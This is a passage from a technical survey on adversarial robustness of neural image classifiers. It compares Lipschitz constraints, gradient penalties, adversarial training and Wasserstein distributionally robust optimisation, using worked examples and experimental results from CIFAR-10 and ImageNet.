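where K is the largest slope allowed. The search starts in a random direction, uses one or more gradient steps to find a direction in which the output changes quickly, and then moves a randomly chosen distance that way. Terjék developed the method for image generators, whose training relies on a second network, the critic, that should be 1-Lipschitz. Earlier attempts to penalise this ratio had used random pairs and worked poorly on CIFAR-10. Terjék's explanation is that random pairs rarely come close to the worst violation, much as random noise rarely finds an adversarial example.

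This penalty captures the steepness that the loss-gradient penalty missed. In that example the score was 40(x − 0.3), whose slope is 40 everywhere, so with K = 1 the penalty is 39 even where the loss is flat. The penalty can also punish harmless ripples in the score that would have little effect on the worst-case loss. And because it is computed only on pairs that the search finds, it provides no certificate for the trained network.

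### Certified accuracy in practice

LipNeXt has the strongest overall certified results among Lipschitz networks. The table shows percentages for ℓ2 budgets, again with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Some of the models were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
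|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On the full ImageNet, a model with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A second model, trained for an ℓ2 budget of 1, reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

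These budgets are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of that size can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about 12 times the ℓ2 budget of 36/255. An ℓ2 certificate for 36/255 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.65/255, less than one step on the 8-bit pixel scale.

The results also indicate that a Lipschitz constraint does not prevent overfitting. Béthune and colleagues derived bounds on the amount of training data needed that do not depend on the size of the network, and concluded that such networks could be any size if the margin is chosen well. But the bounds grow exponentially with the number of input coordinates, so they are of little use for images. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra data, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, while certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from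 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the decline to robust overfitting, and found that adding generated images to the training data helped. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

A certificate's reliability also depends on how L is computed. The power method, a common way to estimate spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the true value from above.

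Rounding can make a certificate false even when L is correct, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and real networks round every operation. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of these networks' certified test images found none at the standard budgets. Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and accuracy stayed at 98.3%, but the rounding errors became about a million times larger. Of the 9,549 test images certified at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, at least 24 had an adversarial example within that budget. Murray's certifier rejects all of these false certificates because it bounds the rounding error over the whole ball and requires the margin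 to exceed that bound too.

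## Three penalties as three kinds of adversary

Adversarial training, gradient penalties and Lipschitz constants can all be derived from one min-max problem in which the adversary perturbs the whole data distribution instead of each input separately. They differ in how the adversary may divide its perturbation budget among the examples.

### Moving a distribution

Think of the training set as n equal piles of probability, one at each input. The adversary carries probability from place to place. It may split a pile and send the parts to different destinations, but it may not change labels. A transport plan lists how much probability travels from each starting point to each destination, and its cost of order p is

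(average of distance^p)^(1/p)

where the average runs over all the probability, including whatever stays put. For p = ∞, the cost is the longest distance that any of the probability travels. The Wasserstein distance of order p between two distributions is the lowest cost of any plan that turns one into the other, and the Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of the data.

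Suppose the data are four points far apart, and the adversary moves one of them by 0.4. The new distribution is at distance 0.1 from the old one for order 1, 0.2 for order 2 and 0.4 for order ∞.

Training then minimises the worst average loss over the ball. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the field back to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order. Equivalently, for finite p, the adversary adds a random vector Z to the input, subject to E‖Z‖^p ≤ r^p. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) use this description in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*.

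With p = ∞, every input may move by at most r, so the problem is adversarial training with ε = r. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) states this for a finite training set. With p = 2, the limit applies only to the root-mean-square move, and with p = 1 only to the average move, so the adversary can leave most points alone and move a few very far.

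An average is never larger than the root mean square, which is never larger than the maximum. For the same radius, the order-∞ ball therefore lies inside the order-2 ball, which lies inside the order-1 ball, so the worst-case loss cannot decrease as the order falls. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that an attacker with a finite order can use this extra freedom to change images near the decision boundary only slightly, leaving room for larger changes to images farther away.

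One can also treat the problem as a game between the classifier and the adversary. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give conditions under which this game has an equilibrium. When it does, the robust solution is also an ordinary solution for the distribution the adversary chooses at equilibrium. The two Gaussians with shifted means were an example.

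### The penalty for each order

Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at example i. Moving that example a short distance sᵢ in the worst direction raises its loss by about gᵢsᵢ. To first order, the adversary therefore maximises the average of gᵢsᵢ while keeping the average of sᵢ^p at or below r^p. Hölder's inequality gives the maximum:

r · (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

This is r times the L^q norm of the loss gradient over the data. For p = ∞, q is 1, and the penalty is r times the mean gradient norm, as in the Taylor expansion at each point. For p = 2, q is also 2, and the penalty is r times the root-mean-square gradient norm.

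The adversary reaches the maximum by making sᵢ proportional to gᵢ^(q−1). With p = ∞ the exponent is zero, so all examples move equally far. With p = 2, an example with twice the gradient moves twice as far. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and nearly the whole budget goes to the example with the steepest loss.

Kuhn and colleagues prove the formula for every finite p above 1, with an error that shrinks faster than r. They assume that the set of allowed inputs is convex, that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate everywhere, and that over long distances the loss rises no faster than a constant times distance^p. They also assume that certain averages of the gradient norm are finite, which is always true for a finite training set. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt's version includes p = ∞. Bartl and colleagues also require that the data almost never lie on the edge of the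 allowed set. MNIST violates this condition because most of its pixels are exactly 0. An adversary restricted to valid images cannot make those pixels darker, so the formula overstates what the adversary can do.

For p = 2, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) bounds the error by hr², where h is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient. This resembles the earlier bound for adversarial training, but here the constant must hold over the whole input space, because an order-2 adversary can move a small amount of probability far outside any ball of radius r.

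The hidden-steepness example shows how much this can matter. The score was 40(x − 0.3), with an example of label −1 at x = 0. At r = 0.1, an ordinary attack cannot reach the boundary at 0.3, and the order-∞ adversary can raise the loss by only 0.0003. An order-2 adversary can move 2.8% of the probability to x = 0.6, where the loss is 12, raising the average loss by 0.33. The first-order estimate is 0.00002 for both. The theorem still holds, because the order-2 rise is about 33r², which becomes negligible next to the first-order term when r is small enough. In this example, r must be far below 0.00001.

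### Three examples at margins 2, 6 and −4

The three examples in the section on linear models have margins 2, 6 and −4, with the logistic loss and r‖w‖* = 1. Their loss-gradient penalties given there, 0.119, 0.002 and 0.982, are the values of r·gᵢ.

| Order | First-order term | Exact increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.368 (mean) | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.571 (root mean square) | 0.577 |
| 1 | – | 1 |

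The increases follow the nesting of the balls, with larger balls giving larger increases. Subtracting 1 from every margin gives the exact value for order ∞. According to the first-order rule, the order-2 adversary lowers the margins by about 0.21, 0.004 and 1.72, so it uses most of its budget on the example that the classifier already gets wrong.

This raises the logistic loss the most but is a poor way to lower accuracy. Bai, Jiang and colleagues attack accuracy under a finite order by replacing cross-entropy with a loss that is zero for every misclassified image, so the attacker doesn't waste perturbation on those images. The order-2 penalty on cross-entropy may therefore not prepare a network for the order-2 attacks that reduce its accuracy most.

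Bai, He and colleagues (2025) use both losses in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They generate the attack with the loss that is flat on misclassified images, then train the network with cross-entropy, because the flat loss provides no gradient for correcting those images. The images also share a budget, so how far one should move depends on the gradients at all the others. To account for this, they estimate the root-mean-square gradient from a random 10% of the training set at the start of each batch.

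A simpler alternative is to penalize the adversary by a fixed amount λ per unit of squared distance. This again lets the adversary treat each example separately, and it leads to the squared gradient penalty that Finlay and Oberman derived. Each λ corresponds to some radius, but Bai, He and colleagues object that a λ chosen in advance may be far from the right value for the desired radius.

### When order 1 gives the Lipschitz constant

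Setting p = 1 in the formula makes q infinite, which suggests a penalty of r times the largest gradient norm among the training points. In the example, that would be 0.982. The correct value is 1, because the adversary can also use slopes away from the training points. It can take a fraction t of the probability at one point and move it a distance r/t. The average move is r for any t, and as t shrinks, the probability moves to where the logistic loss has a slope of nearly 1. Moving the whole third example from margin −4 to −7 raises the average loss by 0.994, while moving a tenth of it ten times as far raises it by 0.999.

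In general, the order-1 adversary can raise the average loss by at most r times the global Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input, since each unit of distance raises the loss by at most that constant. Gao gives a sufficient condition for equality: the input space is unbounded, and the ratio of rise in loss to distance gets arbitrarily close to the Lipschitz constant infinitely far away. Kuhn and colleagues note that equality always holds when the loss is convex in the input and every point of the space is allowed. The logistic and hinge losses of a linear score satisfy this. For both, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that

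worst average loss = ordinary average loss + r‖w‖*

This is the weight penalty outside the loss. Xu and colleagues obtained the same penalty for the hinge loss from a pooled budget, but only for data that no linear classifier separates. The Wasserstein result holds without that condition because the adversary can split an example's probability mass. Suppose the only example has margin 6 and r‖w‖* = 1. Moving all of its mass lowers the margin to 5, where the hinge loss is still zero. Moving a hundredth of the mass a hundred times as far brings that part to margin −94, where the loss is 95, so the average loss is 0.95.

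Equality fails for bounded losses. If a loss never exceeds 1, its increase per unit of distance approaches zero as the distance grows, so moving an example far wastes budget. Suppose the loss is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at margin 1, with ‖w‖* = 1, r = 1 and the same three examples. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the average loss can increase by at most 1. The adversary has a total budget of 3. It uses 2 to move the first example from margin 2 to 0, which raises that example's loss by 1, and the remaining 1 to move a sixth of the second example's mass from margin 6 to 0. The third example already has the maximum loss. The average loss rises by (1 + 1/6)/3 ≈ 0.39, well below the bound.

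A loss that satisfies the Lipschitz inequality with one constant also satisfies it with any larger one, so the inequality alone cannot determine the size of the penalty, as Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) point out in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*. Another condition must ensure that the adversary can exploit the steepest slope.

Neural networks usually have no such guarantee. Images have bounded pixel values, so the adversary can't move them arbitrarily far, and the network may be steepest in a small region far from any training image. In that case, a global Lipschitz penalty protects against more than the order-1 adversary can do.

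### Squared loss and the square-root lasso

For linear regression with the squared loss, order 2 has an exact solution at every radius. Let MSE be the mean squared residual. If example i moves by sᵢ in the worst direction, its residual grows from |eᵢ| to |eᵢ| + ‖w‖*sᵢ. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, the new root-mean-square residual is at most √MSE + r‖w‖*. The adversary reaches this limit by moving each example in proportion to its residual, so

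worst mean squared loss = (√MSE + r‖w‖*)²

Blanchet and colleagues proved this identity. Their transport cost is the squared distance, and they limit its average to δ, so the radius here is r = √δ. Squaring a non-negative quantity does not change where its minimum lies, so the robust solution is the w that minimises √MSE + r‖w‖*. When perturbations are measured in ℓ∞, the dual norm is ℓ1 and the problem is exactly the square-root lasso.

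Adversarial training gives almost the same expression, except that when both are expanded, its middle term contains the mean absolute residual instead of √MSE. For residuals of 0 and 2 with r‖w‖* = 1, the worst mean squared loss is 5.83 for order 2 and 5 for order ∞. The order-2 adversary leaves the perfectly fitted example unchanged and applies its entire perturbation to the other one.

The distributional view also suggests how large r should be. If the ball has to contain the true distribution, standard results require a radius of order n^(−1/d) for n examples in d dimensions, which for images hardly shrinks as n grows. Blanchet and colleagues require only that the ball contain some distribution for which the true coefficients would be the best fit, and for fixed d a radius of order 1/√n is enough. In their experiments, the resulting penalty performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation.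 Gao later showed that, for many other losses too, a radius of about 1/√n is enough for the worst-case training loss to bound the true loss up to a much smaller error.

### Two points on a line

A training set with two points makes it easier to see which parts of the score function each method controls. The class 0 example is at −1, the class 1 example is at +1, and ε = 0.5. The balls around them run from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5, with a gap between −0.5 and 0.5.

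The gradient penalty depends on four numbers, the values and slopes of the score at −1 and +1. Two scores that agree in these numbers are equally good under this penalty, even if one changes sign right next to a training point.

Adversarial training depends on the largest score in the left ball and the smallest score in the right ball. It doesn't constrain the score outside the balls, either in the gap between them or on the far left and right. The decision boundary can lie anywhere in the gap or cross it back and forth, and the score can jump there.

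A Lipschitz constraint limits the slope at every point of the line, but its effect on the gap also depends on the loss. As in the earlier example with points at ±0.2, the average logistic loss is lowest when the two margins are equal and as large as the slope limit L allows. Here each margin is L, so the score has to rise by 2L over a distance of 2. It must therefore equal Lx between the two points, which puts the boundary at 0. Beyond the points, the score can rise or fall, as long as its slope is no steeper than L. With the hinge loss from the previous section and L = 1, the boundary can again lie anywhere in the gap.

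The table compares four scores using the logistic loss. The "step" is the score from the section on Lipschitz constraints that rises from −5 to 5 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. The "step with a dip" is the same score, except that it falls from 5 at x = 0.6 to −5 at x = 0.7 and returns to 5 at x = 0.8.

| Score | Ordinary loss | With gradient penalty | Worst-case loss | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
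| x | 0.313 | 0.448 | 0.474 | 1 |
| 5x | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.079 | 5 |
| Step | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50 |
| Step with a dip | 0.007 | 0.007 | 2.507 | 100 |

The gradient penalty is the same for the last two scores. Adversarial training penalizes the dip but gives the step a lower loss than the straight line 5x, because a steep slope in the gap does not increase the loss. A Lipschitz constraint with L = 5 rules out both steps.

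The step also shows that a Lipschitz penalty is stricter than the order-1 adversary. With r = 0.5, the Lipschitz upper bound on the increase in loss is about 25. But the adversary has to move probability a distance of 1.1 from +1 to reach the low side of the step, and this raises the loss there by only 5, so the actual increase is 0.5 × 5/1.1 ≈ 2.3.

With linear scores wx, the size of the best weight depends on the order of the ball. Under adversarial training with ε = 0.5, no finite weight is best, because the points remain separable under attack. The first-order penalty for order 2 does not limit the weight either, but the exact order-2 problem with r = 0.5 has its minimum at w ≈ 3. However wide the margins are, an order-2 adversary can move a little probability across the boundary, and the loss this causes grows with w. For order 1 with the same radius, the objective is ln(1 + e^(−w))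 + 0.5|w|, and the best weight is zero.

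## What experiments on deep networks show

If the loss were linear throughout the perturbation ball, adversarial training and a gradient penalty of weight ε would have the same objective and should produce equally robust networks. The networks were not equally robust in early experiments. In more recent experiments their robustness is similar, provided the activations are smooth, but they still differ in measurable ways.

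### Early results with gradient penalties

Until recently, gradient penalties usually did worse than multi-step adversarial training. Researchers also distrusted them because shrinking gradients can make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network robust, a problem known as gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman therefore attacked every test image with four methods, one of which uses no gradients, and recorded the most successful attack on each image. They compared a penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with seven-step adversarial training, using ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent under ℓ∞ attacks.

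| Training | Clean | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman say the gradient penalty trails adversarial training by about 5 percentage points. Against perturbations of size 8/255, it trails the network trained at 2/255 by that much, but it trails the network trained at 8/255 by 12.7 points. Adversarial training at 2/255 beat the penalty in every respect except training time.

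Their other results are harder to interpret. Under ℓ2 attacks, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81 with an ℓ2 penalty and 0.74 with adversarial training, but the adversarial training had used ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet, they lacked the compute to run multi-step adversarial training as a baseline. Their best penalised network had the true class among its top five predictions for only 4% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

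### A direct comparison on ImageNet

The most informative comparison so far is by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained Swin-B, an image transformer, on ImageNet in two ways. One run penalised the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at the unperturbed images. The other used adversarial training with three attack steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, following the best published recipe of the time. Both runs started from the same kind of pretrained network and lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data). The team measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a gradient-free one.

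| Training | Clean | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation per batch, because it takes five passes through the network instead of the eight that three-step adversarial training takes.

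The gap between the methods grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. One would expect this if the penalty controls only the linear part of the loss, since the remainder grows faster than the budget. However, adversarial training used a budget of 4/255, and training with a smaller budget might have widened the gap at that budget. In a separate test with a 100-step attack and budgets up to 32/255, the gap stayed below 10 points.

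The penalty needed more weight than it has in the first-order expansion. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues multiplied the loss by 0.8 and the gradient norm by 1.2ε, which made the penalty's weight relative to the loss 1.5 times its value in the expansion. Using 0.6 and 1.4ε raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. A larger weight can partly compensate for the higher-order terms that the expansion omits, since the worst-case loss usually rises by more than the first-order estimate from the gradient at the unperturbed input.

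Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. Doubling the number of iterations in most of the attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. The penalised network was also more accurate on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network (63.6%) than on those made for the penalised network itself (54%). If gradient masking had been the cause, the transferred examples would probably have been more effective than the direct ones.

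On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and a budget of 8/255, the penalty reached 39.6% robust accuracy and 77.7% clean accuracy, while adversarial training reached 42.1% and 69.8%. This comparison is less convincing because the adversarial baseline is weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports 50.5% robust accuracy under the same attack and budget for a similar 18-layer network, using a training method that takes only one attack step. Better tuning might help the penalty too, but the small gap is not good evidence that the methods are nearly equal on CIFAR-10.

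For language models, researchers apply both methods to token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text. The survey *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which gradient penalties usually need less computation but can protect less against targeted attacks. This is a general assessment rather than a measured comparison.

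### Smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference from earlier work to the activation function. Swin-B uses GELU, which resembles ReLU with its corner rounded off. To test this, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or the similar SiLU, and briefly retrained it. They then applied both methods to each version for 50 epochs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

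| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only 1 point with adversarial training.

A single hidden unit that computes s(wx + b), where s is the activation, shows why. The penalty is meant to reduce the unit's slope with respect to the input, which is w·s′(wx + b). With ReLU, s′ is either 0 or 1, so the derivative of the slope with respect to the bias b is zero almost everywhere, even when a tiny change in b would switch the unit off and remove the slope entirely. The penalty can therefore reduce the slope by shrinking w, but not by changing b. With GELU, the derivative is w·s″(wx + b), and s″ is about 0.8 at zero, so the penalty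 can also reduce the slope by changing b. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient of the penalty likewise doesn't account for how each weight affects which units are active.

Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because it differentiates the loss itself, which changes continuously with the weights even in a ReLU network.

The low clean accuracy of the penalised ReLU network also suggests that the optimiser failed. If the only problem had been steep slopes between the training points, the network would have kept its clean accuracy and failed only under attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, even with smooth activations, training could crash unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and started with a very small learning rate.

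A gradient penalty can work with ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman used one to train ReLU networks that reached 91% clean accuracy. One likely reason it worked is that they estimated the gradient with finite differences. This estimate changes continuously with the weights and can detect a kink close to x.

Too much smoothness can reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the activation's maximum second derivative under three forms of adversarial training. One family they used, x/(1 + e^(−αx)), has a maximum of α/2; it is SiLU at α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was highest when the maximum was between 4 and 10, compared with 0.5 for SiLU and 0.8 for GELU. They argue that smoother activations limit what the network can represent, while sharper ones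 increase the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. They ran each setting only once and did not test gradient penalties, for which the best range may be different.

### Similar accuracy, different gradients

For the most part, the penalised Swin-B did not have steep slopes just beyond the training images, although the one-dimensional examples show that a gradient penalty allows them. On average over validation images, the Euclidean norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both robust networks and 28.7 for the ordinary one. The average size of the largest curvature was 0.79 with the penalty, 0.75 with adversarial training and about a million with ordinary training. Penalising the gradient at the data points had thus also removed nearly all the curvature there, which the penalty's formula does not require.

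The differences between the two networks are clearer farther from the clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the path from each clean image to an adversarial example. Very close to the image, the adversarially trained network had a higher loss than the gradient-penalised one, but farther along the path its loss was lower. The two networks' gradients were about equally large at the start, but the penalised network's gradient then grew faster, and so did its curvature relative to the gradient. On random perturbations within the budget, the penalised network's average squared departure from linearity was 2.3 times that of the adversarially trained network. These measurements agree with the path formula, in which the rise in loss depends on the slopes along the whole path, including the gradient at the clean image.

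The adversarially trained network's loss gradients fall into two distinct groups, small ones mostly on correctly classified images and large ones on misclassified images. The penalised network has no such division, and many of its misclassified images have small gradients.

Cross-entropy by default produces the division seen in the adversarially trained network, where the loss gradient is small on correctly classified images and larger on misclassified ones. This is because its gradient with respect to the score fades only when the network is confidently right. At a misclassified image, training can make the loss gradient small only by flattening the score there. A gradient penalty favors this even if the score is steep a short distance away, while adversarial training favors it only if it reduces the worst loss in the ball around the image.

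The first-order theory does not predict this difference, because it gives both methods the same objective. The path formula allows the difference but does not determine its size. The data-weighted perimeter does not explain why adversarial training leaves large gradients on misclassified images. It excludes those images, but that identity is for the zero-one loss, and adversarial training with cross-entropy penalises them heavily. Part of the difference may come from the penalty's weight, because this comparison used the network with weights of 0.6 and 1.4ε.

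The adversarially trained network also has more gradient entries very close to zero than the network trained with a gradient penalty, although its average entry is slightly larger. Both methods penalise the ℓ1 norm to first order, so the tendency of ℓ1 penalties to produce sparse solutions cannot explain the difference. Nearly all the extra near-zero entries belong to the green channel of the images, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could not establish why. Doubling the penalty on that channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Many of the near-zero entries are smaller than one billionth, less than 1/100,000 of the average, so they probably have no direct effect on robustness.

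The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. The largest gradient entries tend to lie along the edges of objects in both robust networks, and elsewhere in the ordinary network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network to align the gradient of a class score with the image's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.8% clean accuracy. When they instead aligned the absolute values of the gradient entries with the edges, the network met the objective with gradients that changed sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it did not become robust.

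### When training on one-step attacks fails

Training on one-step attacks takes less compute than multi-step training, but Mądry and colleagues found that the network may learn to resist only the attack used in training. This failure can happen suddenly, partway through a training run, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting.

A one-step attack goes straight to the edge of the ball, so it can miss a worse point on the way. Suppose the margin along the attack direction is

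m(t) = 3 − 16t(1 − t)

where t = 0 is the clean example and t = 1 is the edge of the ball. The margin is 3 at both ends and −1 halfway between them. The one-step attack jumps over the dip and finds a logistic loss of 0.05, although the worst loss is 1.31. Training therefore has no reason to remove the dip.

A gradient penalty would detect this dip. The margin's slope at t = 0 is −16 and the slope of the logistic loss at margin 3 has magnitude 0.047, so the penalty is 0.76. This may be why Swin-B collapsed under one-step training but not under the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that one-step training of Swin-B began to fail after epoch 43, even with smooth activations and a random starting point for the attack. At epoch 57 the network classified 52% of images correctly under the one-step attack but 9.8% under a 100-step attack.

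Pan recorded such a collapse in detail, training an 18-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy against a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Saving the weights every 100 batches showed most of the fall happening between two consecutive saves:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under the 10-step attack | 44% | 11% |
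| Cosine between one-step and multi-step attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means that the training attack's direction had become orthogonal to the stronger attack's. The network was then effectively training on harmless perturbations, which is consistent with the rise in clean accuracy. Accuracy measured under a weak three-step attack was also misleading, since it rose to 86% during the collapse.

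The training loss was almost useless for predicting the collapse. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. But more frequent measurements showed that the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped.

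Pan concludes that the weights drift because the training loss does not pull them back. The flat training loss supports the claim that nothing in the loss pulls them back, but it does not show what starts the drift. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs, which suggests a systematic push rather than random noise. Pan acknowledges that the drift is biased in plain one-step training and that resetting the weights to their average does not fix the problem there. Resetting worked once Pan added penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. The combined method did not collapse in any reported run and, on CIFAR-100, slightly outperformed a multi-step baseline with about half the computation.

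Another remedy is to make the loss more linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, added a penalty, GradAlign, that pushes the input gradients at the clean image and at a random nearby point to align. It prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap to multi-step training, whereas starting the attack from a random point did not reliably do so. But GradAlign needs double backpropagation, which uses up part of the time one-step training saves.

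Other remedies can be difficult to tune. One method sets small gradient entries to zero before taking the attack step, and *SORA* (2026) found it highly sensitive to the cutoff. Another penalises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the difference between clean and attacked outputs. Training collapsed on datasets with many classes when this penalty had its usual weight of 4, so the weight had to be lowered to 1.

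### Adversarial training and the largest singular value

A network with several outputs has a Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input coordinate, instead of a single score gradient. The largest singular value of J(x) limits how much a small ℓ2 perturbation can change the scores, as measured in ℓ2. If other norms measure the perturbation and the change in scores, the corresponding operator norm of J(x) gives the limit.

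Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, connected this quantity to adversarial training. If the whole ball around x lies in one of the regions where a ReLU network is exactly linear, then

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ = ε · ‖J(x)‖

where f(x) is the vector of class scores and ‖J(x)‖ is the operator norm for the chosen norms. Penalising the largest change in the scores is then the same as penalising the operator norm at the data points. With a single score, J(x) has one row, and the formula reduces to the dual norm of the score gradient.

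Roth and colleagues also showed that the usual attack computes this norm in the same way as the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a direction by J and then by the transpose of J. The attack does this with a forward and a backward pass through the network. Suppose J has singular values 3 and 1, and the starting direction is an equal mix of the two corresponding directions. After one round, the two parts are in the ratio 9 to 1, and after two rounds, 81 to 1. If the singular values were 1.1 and 1, the ratio after one round would be only 1.21 to 1.

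The equivalence is exact only under strict conditions. The ball must stay within one linear region, and the attack's step size must go to infinity, so that each step discards the previous direction. The perturbation and the change in scores must each be measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The attack must also maximise the change in scores, whereas the attack in standard adversarial training maximises cross-entropy. The training objective is therefore an ordinary loss plus a penalty on changes in the output, which resembles TRADES more than the standard min-max problem.

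Roth and colleagues tested how far the connection holds outside these conditions. On CIFAR-10, they trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger residual network with adversarial training and with the singular-value penalty, adjusting the penalty so that clean accuracy matched. The two methods gave about the same robust accuracy under 10-step attacks across a range of budgets. In the seven-layer network, both greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian at test images, and adversarial perturbations pointed mainly along the directions with the largest singular values. This network also stayed nearly linear up to about the training budget, which helps explain why the approximation worked in balls that cross many linear regions.

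In contrast, a penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights barely changed the singular values at the data or improved robustness. That penalty controls only a loose bound for the whole input space. The penalty was mild, chosen to preserve clean accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about networks with a strict Lipschitz constraint.

Another test shows directly that adversarial training acts near the data. Roth and colleagues added noise to an input and counted how many ReLU units stayed in the same state, on or off. Adversarial training and the singular-value penalty both made the states more stable around test images, but neither had an effect around random points far from any image.

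Johnson and Rim found a similar concentration of sensitive directions on MNIST. For each image, they derived seven directions from the network's own activations, without computing an input gradient. Removing these seven of the 784 dimensions from an adversarial perturbation eliminated about two thirds of its effect, while removing seven random dimensions did almost nothing. Larger perturbations switch too many units on or off for these directions to stay accurate, which explains why their training method did worse than multi-step training at larger budgets.

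Roth and colleagues argue that gradient penalties and training on one-step attacks protect poorly because one backward pass does not usually find the direction with the largest singular value. This reasoning applies to an attack that tries to change the scores as much as possible. An attack on cross-entropy only needs to raise the loss, and when the loss is linear within the ball, its gradient gives the best direction in one step. The weakness of both methods against attacks on cross-entropy must therefore come from nonlinearity, which fits the later success of gradient penalties in networks with smooth activations.

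### A theorem for two-layer networks

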